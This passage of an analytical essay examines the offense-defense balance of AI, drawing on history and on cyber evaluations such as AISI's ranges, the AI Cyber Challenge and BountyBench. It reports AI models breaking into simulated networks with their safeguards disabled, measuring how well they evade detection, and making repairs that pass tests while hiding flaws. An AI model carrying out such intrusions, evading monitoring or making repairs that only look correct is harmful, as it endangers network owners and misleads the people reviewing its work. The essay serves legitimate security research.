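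So we can't tell whether defenders gain just from knowing that both sides have improved by the same factor. Defenders can lose ground if AI speeds up attack and patching but does less for discovery, or if it gives a repair team more reports than the team can handle. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching rates, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity.

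### Attacks that defenders cannot saturate

Garfinkel and Dafoe also identify four conditions, shared by their two cases, that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling in other kinds of conflict. The defender must win at any point that it covers fully, and must be able to cover every point if it invests enough. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Offensive-then-defensive scaling can also occur without these conditions. An incomplete repair breaks the first condition, because the attacker can still use a flaw that the defender knows about.

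Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of success. If the enemy launches 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten get through. Equal growth keeps helping the attacker unless the ship can surround itself with so many interceptors that no path is open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think this kind of saturation is more plausible, though far from certain, for a ship defended by a swarm of drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

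The model of software flaws does not cover phishing or attacks with pathogens, which are left to future work. Nobody can patch people the way programmers patch software, so the curve for software flaws is poor evidence that enough investment would eventually protect people from pathogens.

### Who gets a capability first

In the calculation with 1,000 flaws, both sides had equally good tools. In practice, some developers are ahead of others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens to the leading developers' advantage as AI gets cheaper to train. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

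When training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect). A large company therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the large company may have a better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies that spend the most on training will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, and could use their better models to defend against the weaker ones that spread.

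The example of 1,000 flaws illustrates how much such a lead might help the defender. If the defender's model finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker's finds 30%, the attacker has 30 usable flaws, assuming the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the attacker's model also finds 90%, the attacker has 90. A leading developer could respond by building a model that finds 99%, which would cut the attacker's total to 9.

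That response is impossible if no model can find more than 90%. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, further spending brings little improvement, while the access effect keeps helping others catch up. The leader loses the advantage of a better model, and safety depends much more on whether the capability favors attack or defense. A high ceiling could still be good for the defender, since a ceiling at 90% would leave 90 usable flaws, but one at 99% would leave about 10.

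The leader would keep one advantage, the ability to run many more copies of its model, but that may not be enough in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Pilz and colleagues also discuss what changes the size of the lead. Large companies have increased their spending faster than others, which widens it. Publishing a model's parameters removes the cost of training for everyone else, so it can immediately close a gap that would otherwise close gradually. The formal model doesn't determine how long that gap lasts, so its length has to be measured. If a capability strongly favors attack, or if defenses against it would be too invasive, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit its spread.

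### What publication gives each side

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when those arguments apply to research in general.

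Publication helps attackers most when they have the skill and resources to use the knowledge but would not have obtained it otherwise. A scientific insight therefore helps skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and a model's trained parameters help those who couldn't afford to train it.

Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and it draws more people into working on a solution. An effective solution must also exist, at a reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a developer can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. A 2003 discovery of how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key did not meet them, because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium is worse still, because it helps a country build a bomb and gives its neighbors almost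 no help in surviving one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research has less security value than publishing software flaws, and that in many cases it will do more harm than good to security. AI can imitate people, so misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. No software patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices, and software that detects fake ones might have to monitor private calls.

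Shevlane and Dafoe's paper predates language models that can find thousands of software flaws. Publishing one of those models helps defenders find flaws they can patch, so the comparison with computer security fits such models better than it fitted GPT-2. Whether publication helps then depends largely on how quickly people install the patches. Their framework also covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open research, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of developers.

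They argue that researchers should ask which publication decision would be best if the whole field adopted it, and they reject the common defense that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If the best decision is to hold a model back, that is a reason for coordinated restraint, provided enough developers would keep to it.

### When the defender can also attack

All these calculations fix one side as the attacker in advance. This makes sense for a hospital and a criminal gang, but two rival states may each be able to strike first. The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from The Course Correct, uses imaginary countries to illustrate the problem.

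It costs Countryland three times as much to attack Nationplace as it costs Nationplace to defend, a ratio of 3. Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense, a ratio of 1/6. The compound balance is the product of the two:

3 × 1/6 = 1/2

A compound balance below 1 means each country is better at attacking than at defending, relative to its rival. Countryland must spend 3 to attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense, but it must spend 6 to defend for every 1 that Nationplace spends on attack. Countryland therefore has a reason to strike first, even though its attack faces a strong defense. If it builds fortifications that let it spend only 1 on defense for every 1 that Nationplace spends on attack, the compound balance becomes 3 and both countries do better to defend.

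In the essay's story, the fortifications make one conflict safer but another more dangerous. A third country, Stateground, secretly has contagious biological weapons and has never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people. Countryland's new walls reduce that risk, so Stateground is more likely to gain from an attack.

The countries and their ratios are invented, and the essay leaves open how to combine the balances of several conflicts into one. It also accepts that attacker and defender are clear in some cases, such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen. In those cases, the objection does little to weaken the argument for spreading defenses. It matters more for governments, which may use AI both to protect their own networks and to break into their rivals', and may be tempted to attack pre-emptively.

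Even between states, a small shift toward defense may not be an improvement. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that the states' welfare follows a U-shape as the advantage shifts from defense to offense. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, because a state can deter attack cheaply. As offense gains, the states must spend more on arms to keep the peace, and eventually they go to war. Wars are largest, longest and most destructive when neither offense nor defense has much of an advantage. If offense gains further, war remains likely, but one state tends to win quickly and with less destruction, so welfare partly recovers.

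A defensive technology that moved two states from the far offensive end to the middle could therefore leave both worse off, even though a larger shift in the same direction would help them. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, because leaders have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition instead. The recovery at the far offensive end also depends on the winner absorbing the loser, after which neither needs to arm against the other. One of their examples is the unification of Japan around 1600, which ended more than a century of civil war and brought in the Tokugawa government. In their model that outcome is a gain, but Buterin wants strong defenses partly so that no ruler can unite everyone by force. The result also applies only to states that can conquer each other, since a quick victory would not end the threat from a criminal group that can re-form or a pathogen that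 anyone can make.

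## What history shows about shifts between offense and defense

If new technology regularly upset the balance between attack and defense, the effect ought to show up in the number of people killed in war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) looked at war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013 and found almost no long-run trend. The rate varies widely from year to year, but by his reading it was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to overturn the balance.

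Tabarrok makes the same argument about computing and biology. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have never threatened a large part of the online economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the economy and the internet's growing share of it. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, but biological attacks have not become more frequent or more damaging.

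The cyber figures suggest that defenders can keep up, but they had to spend much more to do so, since 4% a year for 40 years is nearly a fivefold increase. The genome figures are weaker evidence. An attacker has to make, grow and spread a pathogen, and cheaper DNA sequencing helps only a little with that.

Tabarrok tentatively explains the stability by pointing out that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to defend what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own systems, so a technology that makes attack easier both helps and hurts them. This explanation fits rival states better than it fits a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive.

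### What war deaths leave out

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance. The balance is specific to two opponents and what they are fighting over, whereas the death rate covers every war in the world. Offense-defense theory also makes conflicting predictions about deaths. States should fight more often when attack is easy, but when defense is strong their wars drag on, as the First World War did, and may kill more people. The death rate could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

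O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. That hints at a very long trend in favor of conquest. But states also grow through purchase and settlement, and the trend can reverse. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up.

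He also thinks the long-run trend matters less than whether one side ever gains enough advantage to destroy the other. An advantage that later disappears can still last long enough for a conquest. A temporary advantage may even be more dangerous than a lasting one, because whoever holds it has a reason to attack before it fades.

The average also obscures the worst wars. On Tabarrok's chart, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have since then. O'Keefe takes this as a sign that weapons have become more destructive, which he distinguishes from giving attackers an advantage. One reader suggested that wars now involve more of the world at once. By that reader's figures, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population but hardly affected the world total. O'Keefe called this a good point, and it weakens his inference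 about weapons, but the average still offers little comfort to someone who fears the worst wars.

Other critics of Tabarrok have pointed out that lone attackers may gain power even if the balance between states stays the same. A man with a sword could kill a few people before somebody stopped him, but in 1995 Timothy McVeigh, with very little help, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City using a truck bomb made largely of fertilizer. Such attacks are too rare to affect a chart of war deaths, and most are not part of a war.

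### Scholars' disputes over the theory

Political scientists have argued over this history for decades. Van Evera defends the theory that war is more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. He tests it on ancient China, the United States since 1789 and Europe since 1789. For Europe, he estimated whom the balance favored in each period and whom leaders believed it favored, and compared this with the amount of war among the great powers:

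| Period | Balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
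| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The amount of war has matched leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense more closely than the actual balance. Beliefs and reality differed only around the First World War, when leaders thought offense was strong even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways meant that attackers suffered extremely heavy losses.

Van Evera made these estimates himself, knowing which wars had happened, so hindsight may have made them match the record of wars more closely. His estimates also include alliances. He thinks attackers gained after 1856 mainly because Britain stopped intervening on the continent and Russia lost interest in maintaining the balance among the western powers, while some changes in weapons helped attackers and others helped defenders. The offense-defense balance, as he defines it, can therefore shift without any new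 technology, so the table doesn't show the effect of weapons alone.

In a 1984 article on eight centuries of military technology, Jack Levy found that scholars used "the offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, from the ease of taking territory to the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis. In his 2005 book *War and the Engineers*, Keir Lieber studied railways, artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that shifts in technology did little to explain why states went to war.

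Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. In March 1918 German troops broke through British trench lines with much the same weapons that had failed for years. They used a short, intense bombardment and small groups of infantry that moved from cover to cover. In July 1944 a large British tank attack in Normandy, Operation Goodwood, failed to break through German defenses arranged in depth, although many theorists class the tank as an offensive weapon.

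Offense-defense theory is mainly about what causes war. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano, 2017) cites a 2005 test by Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney as an empirical rejection of the theory. Even if the theory is wrong about the causes of war, a particular weapon could still make a particular defense useless.

### Cannons against castles

Cannons took away the advantage that high stone walls had given defenders of medieval castles, because the walls were easy targets for heavy guns. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with mobile siege guns, strongholds that might once have held out for months fell within days or hours.

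After cannons shifted the balance toward attackers, Italian engineers built low, thick walls backed by earth, which absorbed the shot. They added angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along the whole length of the wall. Sieges became slow again, and Ostend, in what is now Belgium, held out from 1601 to 1604.

But new defenses took time and money to build. Siena began a program of new fortifications in 1553, about half a century after engineers had started building bastions. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker, the program cost so much that when the enemy attacked, the fortifications were unfinished and no money remained for an army to relieve the city. Siena surrendered in 1555 and lost its independence.

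### What Stuxnet cost

People often cite Slayton's estimate that the United States and Israel spent far more on the Stuxnet worm than Iran spent on defense as evidence against the idea that hacking favors attackers. Her account of where the money went is more useful for judging AI. In her Belfer Center brief, she writes that skilled labor cost both sides more than technology did. The attackers' main expense was learning details such as how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges.

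She thinks organization can also make up for a defender's disadvantages. A large system has so many flaws that the defender is unlikely to find them all first. But the defender has complete access to its own system, while an attacker has only a limited number of ways in. A well-run organization uses this access by checking software for common errors before using it, scanning for flaws continually and installing updates. Two hospitals that run identical software and face the same criminals could therefore have quite different balances between offense and defense.

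In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) describes her figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of breaking in. She once asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said the organizers kept no count because recording every attempt would distract the people making them.

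The benefit is also in dispute. Slayton's brief puts the delay to Iran's nuclear program at under three months, while the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, puts it at a year or more. If each side valued the program at about $10 billion a year, as Slayton estimates, even one month's delay would have been worth roughly $800 million, probably more than the attack cost. The calculation is crude, but it shows how a rich attacker can have good reason to launch an attack that costs many times what the defense does.

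Valeriano called Stuxnet a likely outlier. The Iranian plant was hardened and isolated from outside networks, which made it cheap to protect. Slayton replied that scholars study Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis because they were important, not because they were typical. This reasoning justifies studying Stuxnet, but not applying its ratio of offensive to defensive costs to a hospital whose machines have to be connected.

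### Limits on encryption exports

Opponents of limits on AI sometimes compare those limits with American controls on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the key can read them. For much of the 1990s, companies needed government permission to export strong encryption, which was easy to get only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The 128-bit keys in the American version of Netscape's web browser had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

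The critics are right that the controls hurt ordinary users. Many Americans ended up with the weak browser because it was easier to get. Some websites went on accepting export-grade keys long after the government had lifted most of the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an eavesdropper could trick a browser into using one of these keys, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could often get it elsewhere. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

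It is harder to know whether the controls achieved anything. One of their main purposes was to help American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications, and those agencies don't disclose what they read. In 1996, a National Research Council committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them.

The comparison with AI also has a basic weakness. Encryption mainly protects its users, including criminals, so limiting it limits defense. An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so withholding it hinders both. The encryption controls are therefore good evidence that restricting a protective tool can do lasting damage, but much weaker evidence about restricting a tool that also helps attackers.

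### Nuclear weapons

Engineers learned to defend against cannon within decades, but 80 years after the first nuclear weapons were built, nobody has found an affordable way to protect a country's cities from a large nuclear attack. One warhead that gets through can destroy a city, and an attacker can add missiles and decoys for less than a defender must spend to stop them. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that any additions to Reagan's proposed missile shield had to cost less than the Soviet Union would need to spend to overcome them. No American system has met this condition against an arsenal as large as the Soviet one.

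Van Evera says nuclear weapons give defense an overwhelming advantage, while Buterin lists them as offensive. They are talking about different things. Nobody can reliably protect cities from nuclear weapons, but a state that can retaliate with them is almost impossible to conquer.

To manage the nuclear threat, governments relied on deterrence and agreements rather than defenses. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly because a defense system on one side would give the other a reason to build more missiles. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, after more than half a century of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

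This is the best historical case for restraint where defense is unaffordable, but it is only partly reassuring. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a warning of incoming American missiles was real, and he correctly judged that it was false. Deterrence works only against an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Agreements can also end, as when the United States left the missile-defense treaty in 2002 and when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

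Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, states gain more by cheating on agreements, so they insist on better verification. They also become more secretive, which makes verification harder, and they reach fewer agreements. By his estimates, defense was dominant when the superpowers negotiated. If he is right, governments may find it hardest to agree on restraint where defense is weakest. James Fearon has suggested that states should instead be more careful when war could mean total defeat. Van Evera finds this logical but says very few leaders in the historical record reasoned that way.

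### Too few precedents

A quiet past says little about rare disasters. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each year brought a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group. Then:

chance of 30 years without one = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

If the chance of an attack were 2% each year, thirty years without one would be more likely than not, even though the chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years would be about 64%. If a new technology then raised the yearly chance to 10%, no one could have predicted the increase from the earlier quiet years.

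Tabarrok allows that AI might be different from every earlier technology, or that some threshold might lie ahead, but says that either claim needs a lot of evidence. That is reasonable for most inventions, because people can learn from their failures. But *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions, watching what happens and improving them, which isn't safe when a technology could cause a catastrophe. Italian engineers could learn from the invasion of 1494 because most of Italy's cities survived it. If an attack might kill most people, historical evidence would come too late, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on the weaker systems that already exist.

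## Cyber experiments: AI tested at attack and at defense

Cybersecurity suits such experiments because researchers can build a network, let an AI attack it and see whether it gets in, without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built several of these simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Other researchers have tested how well AI finds and repairs flaws in software. AI has improved quickly at both attack and defense, but it is much easier to tell whether an attack worked than whether a defense did.

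### Attacks on undefended networks

In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, an AI starts inside a simulated company network without passwords and has to reach a protected database. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models kept making progress up to that limit, so they would probably have got further with a higher one.

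A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

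AISI also uses shorter hacking tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The trend is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solved nearly all of them.

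The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. They therefore measure the attacker's side of the cost ratio when the defender spends almost nothing. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

### A network designed to be secure

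AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. AISI had deliberately left a way through The Last Ones, but it left none that it knew of in Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the new range.

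AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

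The test still favored the attacker in several ways. Security software on the machines looked for attacks automatically, but nobody was watching the network or responding. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on simulated machines. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield from them at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the researchers had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

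Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. AISI's caveats would therefore offer little reassurance to a company with a weaker network and no security team.

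Whether a good security team would stop these models depends partly on how well they can hide. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which also tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model succeeded in all of its network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evading detection. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. It had therefore improved least at evading detection, which AISI's ranges hardly test, so a live defender might make more difference than the results from Zero Energy suggest.

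### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI as a defender was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. The organizers had planted most of the flaws.

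ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA gives 37% and 25% for the semifinal a year earlier, but the two rounds used different programs, so the increase can't be credited to better AI alone. An attacker with the same tools might have found the same 54 flaws, including the 11 that the teams found but didn't repair.

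The organizers also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and 11 repairs for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs. By either count, the systems repaired a smaller share of the real flaws than of the planted ones.

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, and ARPA-H compared this with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, a successful task could be as small as a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, and several teams often solved the same problem. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models. Counting 43 planted and 11 real flaws:

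$359,000 ÷ 54 repaired flaws ≈ $6,600 per flaw

A single efficient system would not duplicate work as the seven competing teams did, so it could probably bring the cost below $6,600. Neither figure includes the cost of having people review and install the repairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the gap between the teams' scores. Three teams' systems broke down severely during the final, one of them after running out of memory. An ordinary fuzzer, tested later under ideal conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model. Six of the seven teams found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models. They concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. A company that wants to defend itself with AI would face the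 same engineering problems, in addition to the models' own limitations.

### Repairs that only look right

To test simpler tools, Zhang and colleagues gave two of them, both AI programs, the planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them, and asked for repairs. They first checked automatically that the repaired software still built and passed its usual tests, and that the triggering input no longer worked. Two experts then reviewed the repairs that passed and judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general coding assistant, and 26 of 57 from the other tool to be wrong.

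Some of these repairs hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a flaw made a program run forever, for example, the AI often capped the number of steps. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. The strongest teams in the competition did better, but 16–21% of their repairs were still wrong.

Claude Code's repairs cost about $120 in model fees and took one person-week to review. If this is typical, cheaper AI will lower the cost of writing repairs much faster than the cost of reviewing them.

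### Attack and repair on the same flaws

The competition didn't involve breaking into a system, so its results don't allow a direct comparison of attack and defense, but those of *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) do. The researchers collected 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. They tested eight AI agents on three tasks: finding a flaw without being told where it was, exploiting a flaw after reading a description of it, and repairing a flaw.

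With up to three attempts, the best scores were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them. Three commercial coding products repaired 87.5–90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5–57.5%. The other five agents, which had simpler tools, were about equally good at both. The defensive lead may come as much from the products being designed for writing code as from any advantage of defense over attack. The models date from 2025, and AI has since become much better at finding flaws.

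BountyBench counts an exploit as successful if it works on the flawed program and fails on a repaired version. It counts a repair as successful if the program still passes its tests and one known exploit stops working. A repair that blocks that exploit but leaves another way in would therefore pass. BountyBench acknowledges that testing against more exploits would give more confidence but take more labor.

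OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model repaired 90% of the BountyBench flaws and exploited 47.5%. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, experts found that 38–46% of the repairs made by two simple programs were wrong. If Codex's repairs were wrong at the same rate, its true repair score would be about 49–56%, and most of its defensive lead would disappear. This is only an illustration, because the two studies tested different flaws and AI systems.

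*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* assumes that such errors do not occur, but a contest between AI agents shows their effect. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that defending agents repaired flaws in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents got into the other side's systems in 28.3%. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to meet operational constraints. The study used a single model design and only Linux systems, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, one would expect such constraints to weaken defense, since a company needs repairs that keep its services running.

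### Whether extra computing favors the attacker

If attackers gained more than defenders from each additional dollar of computing, cheaper AI would steadily shift the balance toward attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reported such a difference. It tested AI models at attack on 39 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and at defense on 31 questions about two simulated break-ins, which the models had to answer by searching a company's activity records.

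Most runs had a limit of $2.10 for each puzzle or question. Kassianik and colleagues then checked how each model would have scored if they had stopped it at $0.80:

| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Gain from full budget | Defense score at $0.80 | Gain from full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | +2.6 points | 74.1% | +6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | +18.8 points | 91.3% | +2.6 points |
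| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | +10.3 points | 73.0% | 0 |

The pattern is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on defense than on attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each gained least on the test where they already scored above 90% and had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the best evidence for the pattern. It had room to improve on defense, but doubling its limit to $4.20 raised its defense score by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

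Another problem with the defense test is that its questions and answers have been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions without access to the records, Opus 4.8 still earned half the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. They treat this as a sign that the models may have seen the answers in training. Recalling an answer requires almost no spending, so memory could make the defense scores look insensitive to spending.

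AISI's results support the claim about attack, since the models it tested kept getting further as they used more tokens. But nobody has run an equally demanding test of defense. Kassianik and colleagues present their result as a lesson about test design and don't claim to have settled what AI defenders can do. Their finding that a defender gains more from choosing the right records to search than from sheer effort is plausible, but two old break-ins are too few to establish it.

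### Why defense is harder to score

A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it, but no simple test can prove that a system is secure, because that would mean ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Specialists helped design the Zero Energy network, a government agency reviewed it, and one of the best available models failed every time it tried to break in. All of that suggested the network was secure, but a newer model got in.

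A single successful attack shows that a system can be breached, but a short run of failed attacks is only weak evidence that it is secure. If its attempts are independent, an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 attempts, and even then the test provides evidence only about that attacker.

This asymmetry affects both what researchers measure and what models learn. AI developers often train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding successful attempts, which requires a quick automatic score. Hacking puzzles provide such a score, but monitoring a network for intruders is harder to score because somebody must know what the intruders did and judge how well the model detected it. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argues that public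 tests don't measure whether AI can detect real attackers in real records. CrowdStrike sells detection software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the tests described here support the claim.

AI may therefore seem better at attack than at defense partly because there are more good tests of attack. Part of the lead may also be real, if developers have trained models more on tasks they can score. In that case defenders face better attackers, but the gap could narrow once someone finds good ways to score defensive work. Testing can also favor defense, since automatic tests of repairs pass some wrong ones and so overstate how good AI defenders are.

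Defenders who attack their own systems also benefit from exploits, because a working exploit shows that a reported flaw is real. When AISI used AI models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform, it found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. AI seems to do worse at defensive tasks that can't be checked this way. The security company Simbian tested AI models on finding intruders in real activity records, and SecurityBrief reported that current models fell well short of defending systems on their own.

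### The defender's side of the ratio

None of these experiments measures both halves of the cost ratio for the same target. Based on the Zero Energy results, an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled would typically spend $168 on computing to take over that network from the inside, but the experiment didn't measure what the company would have to spend to stop it. AISI could estimate this by adding a security team, human or AI, and measuring how much the attacker's cost rises. It plans to add active defenses to its ranges, and to test the next version of Zero Energy from outside the network as well as from inside.

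AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might succeed where the AI alone gets stuck. None of the tests show whether organizations would install a good repair once they had it. Haigh urged organizations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and acknowledged that none of his advice was new.

Safeguards are the other big difference between the experiments and ordinary use. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts at the attack puzzles but in only 5 of 93 attempts at the defense questions. A company that controls access to its model can therefore hold back attackers much more than defenders, though refusals like these also stop defenders from testing their own systems. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, never refused and solved 86% of the attack puzzles. So AISI's results with safeguards disabled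 are a better guide to what attackers could do with an open-weight model of similar ability than to what they could do with the versions of Astra that OpenAI sells.

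## Biology experiments and forecasts: what AI adds for an attacker

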